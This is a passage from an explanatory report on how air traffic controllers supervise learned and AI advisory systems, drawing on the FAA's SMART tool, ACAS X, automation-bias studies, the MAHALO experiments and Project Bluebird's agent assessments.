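A pilot who takes over has one aircraft to understand, while a controller who takes back a sector has to know where every aircraft is, where it is going, what instructions its crew has received and what controllers in neighbouring sectors expect. The controller must also know how the aircraft will affect one another. With *n* aircraft there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 15 aircraft make 105. Most pairs will obviously never meet, but the controller has to look at the traffic to know which ones.

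Controllers already rebuild their picture of the traffic at every change of shift. Under US procedures, the incoming controller first studies the position and then gets a briefing from the outgoing controller. Responsibility passes only after the briefing, and both then review the position. After a sudden failure there may be no briefing, and a machine-learning system may have been following a plan that it cannot explain.

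Traffic keeps moving while a controller works out what is happening. If the controller needs five seconds to take in each of the 15 aircraft, 75 seconds will pass before they can start comparing pairs. In that time, two aircraft flying directly toward each other at 450 knots each would get almost 19 nautical miles closer.

Measurements of how long controllers need to take back a whole sector are hard to find. The 12-second delay that Griffiths and colleagues found with a resolving aid came from students who were already watching the traffic and had to deal only with single missed conflicts. It would be a poor estimate for a controller who has to rebuild the entire picture. Casner's results also give some reason to worry about controllers' skills, because projecting traffic and planning ahead resemble the cognitive work that pilots did badly. However, controllers and pilots may not forget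 at the same rate.

Controllers can gain time by asking colleagues for help or stopping more aircraft from entering the sector. These measures work only if one team can handle the traffic already there. If an air traffic service uses automation to admit more aircraft than its controllers could handle without it, even an alert controller whose skills have not declined may be unable to take over.

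## How does supervising a learned system differ from supervising an autopilot?

Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), the most prominent AI system in American air traffic, influences how many aircraft reach a sector and when. The FAA began limited use of SMART around Washington's three main airports on 21 September 2026. On 10 November it announced an expansion to all 22 en-route centres, according to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026).

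SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict where demand will exceed capacity. It then recommends changes to routes and schedules. The FAA calls it AI, but members of Congress have had to ask which models it uses, so it is unclear how much of it is learned from data.

FAA specialists in Washington review SMART's output and send recommendations to the agency's national command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities concerned, where local managers decide whether to act (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers*). Staff can consider changes hours or days ahead (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). A controller has far less time to respond to a conflict alert. SMART would probably be Level 1B on EASA's scale, because it supports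 a choice that people make.

Accounts differ on who decides whether to follow the system's recommendations. Klawans (2026), in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*, quotes a New York Times report that controllers can heed or ignore them, while Ryan and Pope say local managers make that choice. In October, 25 members of Congress asked whether controllers could override a recommendation that their managers had accepted, according to Airways' *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System*. Until the FAA answers, it is hard to tell whether a safety assessment should test supervision by controllers or by managers.

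Several people look at each recommendation, but they may all rely on the same forecast. In Skitka's experiments, pairs of students missed as many of the aid's failures as individuals did. A local manager may do better than a second student, because the manager knows the airspace and can spot a bad plan from experience.

### Planning traffic and separating aircraft

The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes SMART as a planning layer that leaves controllers to keep aircraft apart. Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union NATCA, has also called SMART a tool for planning ahead and said that humans will separate the aircraft.

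Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has blurred this distinction. According to AeroXplorer's *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies*, he said that a controller would get notice to change a flight path slightly and "deconflict it an hour and a half or two hours" ahead, instead of 15 minutes. But an aircraft flying at 450 knots covers 900 nautical miles in two hours, so a 2% error in its forecast average speed would put it 18 nautical miles from its predicted position, more than three times the usual minimum separation. Such a forecast can be good enough to show that a sector will be crowded, but not that two particular aircraft will pass safely.

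A bad planning decision usually wastes time and fuel, and controllers have a chance to correct it before aircraft come close. But it can still affect safety if it sends too many aircraft into one sector. The FAA's fact sheet lists new capacity for airlines, cargo operators and air taxis among SMART's benefits. If the FAA fills that capacity, controllers will have more traffic to manage when a forecast is wrong or the system fails.

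### The case for SMART and the doubts about it

The FAA argues that the present system reacts to bottlenecks instead of predicting them, and that staff must gather information from many screens and spreadsheets. In *MODERN SKIES* (2026), FAA administrator Bryan Bedford predicted fewer delays and less work for controllers. The agency said that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight.

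That comes to 30 hours of flying time over 50 days, at fewer than four flights a day. The published figures don't include how many recommendations managers rejected or how many were wrong, so nobody can tell whether managers are reviewing the recommendations well or simply approving them.

The union's support rests on a similar hope about workload. Daniels said of the wider modernisation programme that controllers could focus more on critical work if technology took over more of the routine work (WYSU, 2026). The experiments give some reason for caution, because participants did not always use the capacity that automation freed. Routine work can also help controllers keep track of the traffic.

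The lawmakers wanted the FAA to pause SMART while it answered questions about training, accuracy, and performance in severe weather or with degraded data. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation, because the national expansion came on day 50. The FAA told reporters in October that testing and training were continuing, but its November announcement did not answer the questions. One sceptic, Representative Don Beyer, had been partly reassured by a conversation with Bedford (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). Other critics said the system would not solve air traffic control's bigger problems (Rose, 2026, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*).

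Airline dispatchers, who plan flights and follow their progress from the ground, were already using a tool from SMART's supplier, Air Space Intelligence. Alaska Airlines adopted the tool, Flyways, in 2021. It suggests routes and the dispatcher chooses. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) quotes a manager, Bret Peyton, who said the dispatchers were sceptical at first and feared it would "run rogue and make weird decisions". He said they accepted it fairly quickly once they saw the results.

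The airline credits Flyways with saving about a million gallons of fuel a year, so the dispatchers had good reason to use it. But seeing a tool work well doesn't show people when it will fail. The airline's experience may also be a poor guide to SMART, because a national planner has to balance many airlines' flights against one another.

### ACAS X: computed, but not learned from data

ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems developed to succeed TCAS, lies between hand-written automation and learned functions. TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote, such as thresholds for the time left before two aircraft are closest. For ACAS X, engineers wrote a model of how aircraft are likely to move and assigned penalties to near collisions, alerts and changes of instruction. A computer then calculated the action with the lowest expected penalty for every situation the model covers.

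The computer works backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest. If *s* is the current situation, *a* a possible action and *s*′ a situation that may follow, the lowest expected cost from *s* onwards is

*J*(*s*) = min over *a* of [*c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *J*(*s*′)].

The first term is the immediate cost of the action. The sum weights the cost of each possible next situation by its probability. The results go into a large table, which the aircraft's computer reads in flight.

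Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 1. Without an alert, the chance of a near collision is 0.5%, so the expected penalty is 5. An immediate alert cuts the chance to 0.1%, for an expected penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Waiting a second before deciding leaves a 0.15% chance, but only 30% of such encounters will then need an alert, so the expected penalty is 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.8. The system therefore waits, although no engineer wrote a rule telling it to wait in that situation.

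Pilots may therefore find the timing of an ACAS X alert hard to explain, even though the system learned nothing from data. Engineers can trace any entry in the table to the costs and the model of aircraft movement. If the model is wrong, they can still read its assumptions.

Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to imitate such a table using about a thousandth of the storage. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, then proved that networks of this kind obeyed certain safety rules throughout defined ranges of inputs, and found a case in which one broke another rule. Engineers may therefore be able to prove that a network follows a rule even when its parameters are opaque, if they can state exactly what the system must do. Stating this is easier for two aircraft on a collision course than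 for traffic across a country.

ACAS X also shows the limits of supervision in flight. The pilot has seconds to respond and must normally follow the instruction, so engineers have to do most of the checking beforehand. A learned function that gave equally urgent advice would also need most of its checking done before flight.

### Errors without a warning flag

An autopilot can disconnect with an alarm when its airspeed sources disagree, as it did on Air France 447, because engineers anticipated that fault and wrote a test for it. A neural network does the same arithmetic on whatever numbers it receives, and a wrong answer has the same form as a right one. For example, a speech recogniser might mistake "two three zero" for "three three zero" and put 33,000 feet on an aircraft's radar label instead of 23,000, and the label would look normal.

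Conventional automation also fails silently, as it did in Mosier's simulator. But engineers can often foresee its faults and test for them, which is harder with a learned system because nobody wrote its rules.

For some tasks, ordinary software can catch a learned system's errors, whatever their cause. If a learned function proposes a heading, a separate program can project the aircraft's path and reject the heading if it would bring the aircraft within five miles of another. The projection will sometimes be wrong, but engineers can list the possible reasons. No comparably simple test exists for advice to delay a flight by ten minutes.

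### Performance outside the training data

Little constrains a model's output where it had few training examples. Suppose a model has learned to predict climbs mostly from heavily loaded airliners, which climb at 2,000 feet per minute. If it predicts the same rate for a nearly empty one that climbs at 3,000, the aircraft will get from 10,000 to 30,000 feet about three minutes and 20 seconds earlier than predicted. At 420 knots over the ground, that is some 23 nautical miles before the expected place.

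A conventional predictor with the wrong weight would make the same mistake, but its engineers could find the assumed weight in the code and warn controllers about light aircraft. The learned model's engineers would have to discover the gap from the data or from errors in service.

An average accuracy figure can hide such gaps. Suppose a system is right 99.9% of the time in ordinary traffic, which makes up 98% of cases, and 55% of the time in the rest:

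| Traffic | Cases | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,800 | 99.9% | about 10 |
| Unusual | 200 | 55% | 90 |
| All | 10,000 | 99% | about 100 |

A controller who could recognise the unusual cases would need to check only 2% of the advice to cover 90% of the errors. Bowden's participants caught failures more often when they expected low reliability, so warning controllers about unusual cases could help. But these cases may not look unusual to a person. A controller would notice a thunderstorm but might miss a slight change in the timing of the radar data that took the inputs outside the range of the model's training data.

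### Confidence scores that may be wrong

Developers can give supervisors a confidence score with each piece of advice. The scores are calibrated if, for example, nine in ten outputs marked 90% are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the networks they tested were often overconfident, although a simple adjustment after training greatly improved the scores. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) found in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that calibration tended to worsen as test data moved further from the training data, which is when people most need reliable scores.

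Even scores that are well calibrated on average may be of little use. In the traffic example above, a system that attached a score of 99% to every output would be perfectly calibrated overall, but the scores would not help a controller find the 200 cases in which nearly half of the advice was wrong. The controller needs scores that separate good advice from bad and stay accurate in unfamiliar traffic.

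An autopilot's status light has a simpler meaning than a learned function's confidence score. A pilot can misread the light, but does not have to decide whether "approach mode, 93%" is high enough to continue. With a learned function, somebody has to choose a confidence threshold, and the right one depends on how much harm an error would do.

### Behaviour changed by updates

People learn where a system tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge out of date. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, found that a more accurate model could make a person and an AI system perform worse together if its new errors clashed with what the person had learned.

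Suppose a conflict detector makes 100 errors a year, all involving slow turboprops. Controllers know this, so they catch 90 and miss 10. After retraining, the detector makes 20 errors with turboprops and 30 with other aircraft. If controllers still catch 90% of the turboprop errors but only 10% of the others, they will miss 2 + 27 = 29, nearly three times as many as before, even though the detector makes half as many errors.

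Manufacturers also update autopilots, and differences between versions have surprised pilots. But engineers can normally describe a changed rule in a bulletin. Retraining a learned system can slightly change thousands of its outputs, with no single rule to describe. Developers can compare the old and new versions on recorded traffic and tell controllers where they differ most, though this only covers situations in the recordings.

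A system can also give new advice without changing. SMART updates its forecasts through the day as conditions change, but that alone does not mean its model has changed. A manager who sees a different recommendation may be unable to tell whether the model changed or only the conditions did.

### Advice that takes as long to check as to replace

A controller can often judge a proposed heading by looking at the traffic around the aircraft. But a manager checking a forecast that a sector will be overloaded in three hours has to estimate departures, weather, routes and staffing, which is most of the work SMART is supposed to do.

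Let the task take *m* minutes unaided and let checking the advice take *v* minutes. If a share *e* of the advice is wrong and the person must then do the task again, checking everything saves time only when

*v* + *em* < *m*, or *v* < (1 − *e*)*m*.

When checking the system's advice takes as long as doing the work, the advice saves time only if the person leaves some of it unchecked. An organisation in that position cannot get both full checking and large savings in labour.

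Even the outcome may not show whether the advice was right. If managers reroute ten flights and the sector stays clear, either they prevented congestion or none was coming. Managers can therefore mistake a false prediction for a correct one, and may come to trust the system more without good reason. The FAA could learn more by recording forecasts that managers did not act on and comparing them with the traffic that followed.

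Conventional planning software is also hard to check, because it too makes predictions. An autopilot holding 35,000 feet is much easier to check, because a pilot can compare the selected altitude with the altimeter. Some of the difficulty of supervising learned systems therefore comes from the tasks people now give to software, and would remain even if engineers had written every rule.

### New ironies or more automation?

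In *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Endsley argued that Bainbridge's warnings still apply and that AI adds difficulties of its own. The more intelligent and adaptive a system becomes, the less people can understand it, recognise its limits and biases, or compensate for its shortcomings. Systems that communicate naturally can make this worse, because fluent language is little evidence that a system is trustworthy. Her first irony is that AI is still not that intelligent, so people have to supervise it despite these difficulties.

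Endsley's argument is conceptual, not experimental. Its first irony has become outdated fastest as AI has improved, but the others do not depend on AI being weak. A system that rarely makes errors gives its supervisor even fewer chances to learn where it makes them.

One can object that learned systems are simply more automation. The four-stage model classifies a system by what it does, regardless of who or what wrote its rules. Pilots never read the autopilot's code either, and Sarter and Woods found that even experienced pilots misunderstood its modes. A crew that hears "climb" has the same job whether the instruction came from TCAS rules or an ACAS X table. People stop checking because they are busy and have seen few failures, and neither reason depends on how developers built the system.

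The older research on autopilots is a better guide to why people stop checking a learned system, and to the errors they will make, than to the training that would prevent those errors. Airlines could teach Sarter and Woods's pilots the rules they were missing, and engineers could compare the machine's state diagram with the pilots' understanding. A learned function may have no compact set of rules to teach.

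Each classic finding depends on particular conditions, and learned systems do not always meet them:

| Finding | Condition it depends on | Do learned systems meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| People check reliable automation too little | Other tasks compete for attention, and failures are rare or unnoticed | Yes, especially when errors raise no flag |
| People respond worst to the first failure | They have seen few or no failures before | Yes if the system is very accurate; no for a prototype that errs often |
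| People follow wrong advice | Accepting it is easier than checking it | Yes, especially where checking means redoing the task |
| False alarms weaken compliance | People discover that the alarms were false | Usually for conflict alerts; often not for congestion forecasts |
| Warnings about low reliability improve detection | Someone knows when failures are likely | Only where developers have found the weak spots |
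| Operators confuse modes | The system has distinct states | Yes for the software around the learned function; only loosely inside it |
| More automation makes takeover harder | The person stops making decisions and must then act quickly | Yes for a system that separates aircraft; less so for planning |
| Unused skills fade | The system does the work for long periods | Yes, however developers built it |

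The direction of these effects carries over to learned systems better than their size. The 33% detection rate from 1993 came from people watching gauges whose failures they could easily see. A controller supervising a learned function might detect a larger share of errors if they look absurd, or a smaller share if they look sensible.

### Automation bias in other fields

Studies outside aviation can test whether people still follow wrong advice when they believe it comes from modern AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-generated suggestions for labelling data. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions.

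The extra work seems to have discouraged people from finding errors. An air traffic display may likewise encourage controllers to accept a suggested heading if accepting it takes one click but rejecting it means entering a new one by hand.

People with favourable attitudes to AI also accepted more errors, while sceptics were more accurate. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so this result is weaker evidence about cause. Griffiths and colleagues found that higher trust went with better detection, which seems to conflict with this result. However, they tracked changes in each person's trust during a session, while the annotation study compared people with different general attitudes. Neither finding shows that employers can make controllers vigilant by making them distrustful.

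Most annotation workers have less training than controllers and less to lose from a mistake. A 2025 review found weaker automation bias among experts doing their real tasks, which is a good reason not to assume that the bias found in students or online workers is as strong in aviation. Experts can often form their own view before they see the advice, and they know what a plausible answer looks like.

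Weaker bias can still be substantial. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
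| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the advice was wrong, the very experienced radiologists resisted it more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong classification more than half the time. The groups were small, and the radiologists knew they were in a study, so the percentages may not match hospital practice.

These radiologists could all see the scan and judge it without the suggestion. Similarly, a controller can check a proposed heading against the radar picture. But a manager reading a congestion forecast for three hours ahead may have no independent forecast to compare it with, and expertise is then likely to offer less protection.

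## What happened when controllers worked with learned systems?

Controllers have worked with advisory systems in several simulator experiments, but some of these systems did not use machine learning, and one was not automated. Most of the researchers wanted to know whether controllers would accept good advice, because controllers had refused to use several earlier tools for resolving conflicts. The experiments provide much less evidence on whether controllers would catch bad advice.

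### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an experiment with 16 controllers from Shannon in Ireland, three of them trainees. They first solved conflicts by hand. About three weeks later, they handled the same conflicts with what they believed was an automated adviser. Each piece of advice actually replayed either the controller's own earlier solution or a colleague's different one. The researchers had rotated the map and renamed the exit points to disguise the traffic, and controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

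The replays let the researchers test strategic conformance without first having to build software that could imitate a controller.

| Source of the advice | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's own solution | 192 of 256 (75%) | 64 |
| A colleague's solution | 145 of 256 (57%) | 111 |

Controllers also responded about a second faster to their own solutions, but still rejected a quarter of them. This suggested that they either distrusted automation or did not solve the same conflict the same way each time.

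Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, looked into both explanations with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. Each controller solved one conflict four times. Most were consistent in some respect, such as always turning one aircraft behind the other, but fewer chose the same aircraft and turned it the same way every time. A replay of a controller's earlier solution could therefore differ from what the same controller would do next.

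To test for distrust, the researchers told the five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from a human controller and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, so the label could have made almost no difference. In a questionnaire, two participants reported accepting advice they did not agree with. One explained that they "had no reason to distrust" the suggestions.

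At Shannon, controllers accepted 75% of the advice in heavy traffic and 57% in light traffic. Westin suggests that time pressure may have kept them from evaluating the advice fully. This would have done no harm in the experiment, because every solution worked and the researchers had told the controllers so. If some of the advice had been wrong, controllers might have been most likely to accept it when they were busiest.

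### MAHALO: personal, group and optimal advice

The MAHALO researchers replaced the replays with computer models. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, analysed results from 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden, who had on average about 21 and 17 years of experience. Each controller solved 36 conflicts by hand and returned four to six weeks later to work with advice of three kinds:

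| Advice | How the researchers produced it | Learned? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | From patterns they found in that controller's earlier solutions | No |
| Group | With a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions | Yes |
| Optimal | With reinforcement learning that adjusted an existing algorithm | Partly |

The researchers had planned to train a separate network for each controller, but 36 solutions per controller were too few. They trained group networks instead, with 720 solutions for the Italian network and 1,296 for the Swedish one, which also used the Italian data. Each network received a picture of the headings open to an aircraft and chose a range for the turn, such as 11 to 15 degrees.

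The optimal advice came from an existing algorithm that steered each aircraft as if other aircraft repelled it and its destination attracted it. Reinforcement learning mainly adjusted the algorithm's target separation and how far ahead it looked.

The researchers also varied transparency, meaning how much the display revealed about the reasons for the advice. The simplest display showed a line for the proposed heading. A second version added a diagram of the headings that would lead to a conflict, and a third added a sentence explaining the solution, including how far apart the aircraft would pass. In each of 18 short runs, an automated agent did routine work such as handing aircraft to the next sector, and the controller responded to one piece of conflict advice.

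Controllers in Italy and Sweden preferred different advice. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed more with the optimal advice than with the personal or group advice. They generally accepted the optimal advice unchanged but usually altered the other two kinds by a few degrees. In one Swedish scenario, controllers agreed least with the optimal advice and often altered it.

This was probably because "optimal" meant different things in the two countries. In Italy, the advice came 20 seconds into the run and aimed for the aircraft to pass about seven nautical miles apart. In Sweden, it came more than a minute later and aimed for about 10.5 nautical miles. Controllers tended to respond better when the target was close to the distance they usually chose. In one Italian scenario with the fullest display, controllers whose usual distance was close to the target typically left it unchanged,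 while the others typically changed it by about 2.6 nautical miles.

More transparency did not make controllers more accepting of advice overall. In one Italian scenario, it raised agreement with the group advice but lowered agreement with the personal and optimal advice. Westin and colleagues reason that a controller who can see the intended distance can also see that it differs from the one they would have chosen. If so, the display gave controllers a better basis for their decision even when agreement fell.

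The evidence on workload is weak. Workload rose as the advice became less personal in one of the four scenarios, and the increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). If the type of advice had no effect, four independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time.

The researchers concluded that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. The Swedish results support this better than the Italian ones, and a trained model did not produce the personalised advice in either country. The researchers also did not include deliberately wrong advice or measure whether controllers detected errors. A controller who changed a heading by ten degrees may have been correcting a weakness in the advice or following a preference.

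### Why acceptance is not supervision

An acceptance rate combines decisions about right advice with decisions about wrong advice. If a share *e* of the advice is wrong, and a controller accepts a share *r* of the right advice and *w* of the wrong advice, the acceptance rate is

(1 − *e*)*r* + *ew*.

Good supervision requires a low *w*, but when errors are rare, *w* hardly affects the total. Suppose that four controllers each receive 1,000 pieces of advice, ten of them wrong:

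| Controller | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 990 | 10 | 100% |
| Rejects only the errors | 990 | 0 | 99% |
| Rejects much unfamiliar advice but no errors | 740 | 10 | 75% |
| Rejects much unfamiliar advice and all errors | 750 | 0 | 75% |

A controller who never checks the advice and one who catches every error can have acceptance rates only one percentage point apart, so the acceptance rate barely distinguishes the worst supervisors from the best. Researchers cannot estimate *w* from an experiment that includes no wrong advice.

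Researchers also cannot wait for errors to occur on their own. The 32 controllers in the MAHALO analysis responded to 576 pieces of advice in total. If a system made one error in every 1,000 pieces of advice, researchers would expect fewer than one error in 576.

Agreement ratings have a similar weakness, because a controller may sincerely agree with bad advice. Low workload is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the system has taken over work the controller didn't need to do or that the controller has stopped checking.

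A tool can help controllers only if they are willing to use it. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues report in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (2023) that controllers rejected some valid solutions simply because they would have solved the conflict differently. Assessing an unfamiliar solution may also add to their workload. Personalised advice could reduce both problems.

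Personalisation can increase acceptance without making the advice any better. Westin warns that it can influence trust independently of how well the system performs. A model that copies a controller's solutions may also copy that controller's mistakes. If a controller habitually allows too little room for strong winds and the model learns to do the same, its advice will look right to that controller, who is responsible for checking it.

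Cocchioni and colleagues found the greatest benefits with highly personalised automation that had low transparency, and concluded that transparency is not necessarily required as long as the system is effective. That may help automation gain acceptance, but it is poor advice for supervision, because the controller is there in case the system is not effective.

Westin and colleagues proposed that new tools start with advice that closely matches each controller's style, then gradually move towards better solutions as trust develops. This could help controllers learn improved methods. But controllers would develop that trust on familiar solutions, which they could check easily, and then apply it to unfamiliar ones.

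### Project Bluebird: an examination for software

The agents in Project Bluebird controlled simulated traffic themselves instead of advising a controller. The project is a partnership between the British air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) assessed two of the project's prototype agents against the standards for trainee controllers.

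Neither agent was a learned system. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts and studying training materials. One set keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes and reduces the time they spend below their cruising height. Falcon represents each aircraft's plan as a series of points and heights, and tries variations until it finds a plan that is safe, efficient and takes the aircraft to its required exit. Falcon resembles learned systems in one way, since nobody wrote the particular solutions it finds. Developers could put a learned agent through the same assessment.

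New NATS controllers take a five-month basic course with about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. The course follows requirements from the UK regulator. In 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, the researchers adapted the practical part for software. They assessed four skills:

- safety;
- controlling, or giving effective instructions;
- planning;
- coordination, which means handing aircraft to the next sector as agreed.

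The researchers left out radio communication and human factors, such as a trainee's resilience after mistakes. The agents sent their instructions straight to the simulator, and the researchers set the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance. Even a full pass by an agent would therefore have shown less than a trainee's pass does.

Each agent controlled three half-hour exercises that the researchers had not used to develop it. College instructors watched, graded each skill on a four-point scale and gave written reasons. A certified assessor then read the reports and made the final decision. An agent had to be satisfactory in all four skills to pass.

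| Agent and test date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

In January, Hawk failed to get three aircraft to their agreed exit heights. The assessor also thought its plans were short-term and did not always account for the wider traffic. Its developers changed the rules so that it would identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and in August every aircraft left at the agreed height. Falcon had met its exit conditions from the start because its developers had made them a requirement of every plan. Instructors found its controlling harder to recognise because it favoured highly optimised paths over the orderly, repeatable methods that trainees learn.

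Both agents failed on safety even though neither let aircraft come closer than the minimum separation. The assessor faulted Hawk for one unsafe instruction and six failures to "ensure" separation. To ensure separation, trainees learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more and events do not go quite as expected.

Suppose an aircraft at 28,000 feet needs to climb to 34,000 feet and will cross the path of another at 31,000 feet in three minutes. If it climbs at 2,000 feet per minute, it will be 3,000 feet above the other aircraft when they cross, but at 1,000 feet per minute it will be at the same height. A controller can ensure separation by stopping the climb at 30,000 feet until the aircraft have passed. An agent may clear the aircraft straight to 34,000 feet many times without a loss of separation.

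These failures show that supervisors of such an agent need to examine its plans as well as watch for aircraft that get too close. To catch the faults, someone had to look at each plan and ask what would happen if an aircraft climbed slowly or a pilot took longer to respond. A supervisor who only watched the distance between aircraft would have found nothing wrong in any of the exercises, and neither would a researcher who judged the agents by counting losses of separation.

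The instructors could recognise unsafe control by the agents, but they had better conditions than most supervisors. They were watching specifically for faults, did not have to control traffic at the same time, and did not have to decide within seconds whether to take over. The results therefore do not show that a controller responsible for live traffic would notice unsafe control in time.

To test the grading, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors judge each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. They call this strong agreement. It was well above chance, but one instructor could still worry about a plan that another accepted. Instructors were about equally consistent when grading people and machines.

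The assessment also had no independent list of every fault the agents committed. Researchers would need one to calculate what share the instructors missed.

### How controllers come to trust colleagues and tools

Controllers already work alongside others whose decisions they cannot fully check. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, studied how controllers do this as part of Project Bluebird. For this ethnographic study, they observed controllers at work in two UK operations rooms and trainees in simulators, and held recorded discussions with 12 controllers and with college instructors. The controllers used conventional tools, including one for detecting conflicts, rather than learned agents.

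UK controllers work in a "watch", a group that follows the same shift pattern. Members learn to trust each other's skills by working together. When an aircraft passes between sectors, the two controllers agree on its heading and height, and colleagues consider it bad controlling to break that agreement. Controllers can therefore learn in detail who keeps agreements and how each colleague handles difficult traffic.

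Controllers on a watch also learn about their tools from each other. One described watching which heights and shortcuts colleagues used and talking with them about why. Another said that a tool was right about 90% of the time but needed caution in certain situations: "I've been caught out here before." A third recalled that at least half of the potential conflicts one tool displayed were not real, so controllers had to become good at filtering them out.

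Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge "trust contours", because a controller may trust a tool in one situation and doubt it in another. They argue that a tool doesn't have to be perfect if its users can recognise where it is weak. The idea is close to calibrated trust, but adds that people learn when to trust a tool partly from their colleagues. However, the evidence comes from observation and controllers' own accounts. The researchers did not compare controllers' beliefs about a tool with a record of its errors, or count the errors that controllers missed.

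A software agent could offer some of what controllers value in a colleague. It might keep agreements more reliably than a person, as Falcon did. But it cannot share responsibility for the traffic, and colleagues' disapproval does not make it more careful. Controllers can fairly safely assume that a colleague with the same training who is good at easy tasks will be good at hard ones, but they cannot assume this of a learned agent. It may even handle a complicated crossing well and then fail on a simple one that was missing from its training data.

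Controllers would also have to learn an agent's weak spots, and finding them by being caught out is risky. Sharing experience helps considerably. If each controller meets a particular fault once in five years, a group of 20 will meet it about four times a year. An update that changes the weak spots would make some of that shared knowledge obsolete, and the knowledge would never include a fault that nobody recognises.

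Controllers who work alone for a few hours in an experiment can't exchange experience. The results could therefore underestimate how well controllers would do if they had time to learn from each other. The results could also overestimate this, because controllers on a watch can pass on misplaced confidence as easily as useful warnings. Procter and Rouncefield found that watches use the same tools differently, so a result from one group may not hold for another.

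### A remote-tower assistant and other recent trials

The HAIKU project's assistant for remote towers can take certain routine actions unless the controller vetoes them. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, licensed controllers worked with a prototype in simulations and said they would want special training before using such a system. The project focused on machine learning, but the description of this prototype covers its tasks and authority, so it is unclear how much of its behaviour was learned.

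The paper used the prototype to test a list of 165 design requirements. Design teams went through the list and found it useful for clarifying, among other things, how the tower assistant and the controller should work together and deal with errors. Their feedback is evidence that the list helps designers, but it does not show how often the assistant failed or how many of its errors controllers caught.

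As in CODA's Proactive-Strong mode, an action goes ahead unless the controller vetoes it. Suppose the assistant plans 500 actions, five of them wrong, and the controller vetoes two of the wrong ones. The other 498 go ahead, including three wrong ones, so the controller appears to have accepted 99.6% of the assistant's decisions. That figure doesn't show how many of them the controller looked at.

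The Shannon researchers compared requiring a controller's approval with allowing a veto. After 15 seconds, advice either lapsed unless the controller had accepted it or took effect unless the controller had rejected it. They found no difference between the two, but controllers nearly always answered before the time ran out. Those controllers were expecting advice in a two-minute scenario. A tower controller who has watched an assistant do routine work correctly for hours may be slower to object.

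*Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (2025), from the French civil aviation university ENAC, describes simulator tests held there in March 2025. The project aimed to learn how controllers interact with explainable AI in remote towers and how far they trust it. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* describes another trial, in which ENAC and Airbus Defence and Space tested a digital assistant that helps controllers fit new kinds of aircraft into their traffic. To judge how well controllers supervise these assistants, researchers would need to record when the assistant was wrong and whether the controller noticed, which trust ratings and successful runs don't show.

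Speech recognition may be the easiest place to start, because learned speech recognisers make mistakes without experimenters having to introduce them. European researchers have tested systems that show the controller each recognised command and accept it automatically unless the controller corrects it. Researchers can compare the recordings with the commands the system finally accepted to count how many errors controllers corrected and how many they did not.

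## What happened when pilots worked with learned systems?

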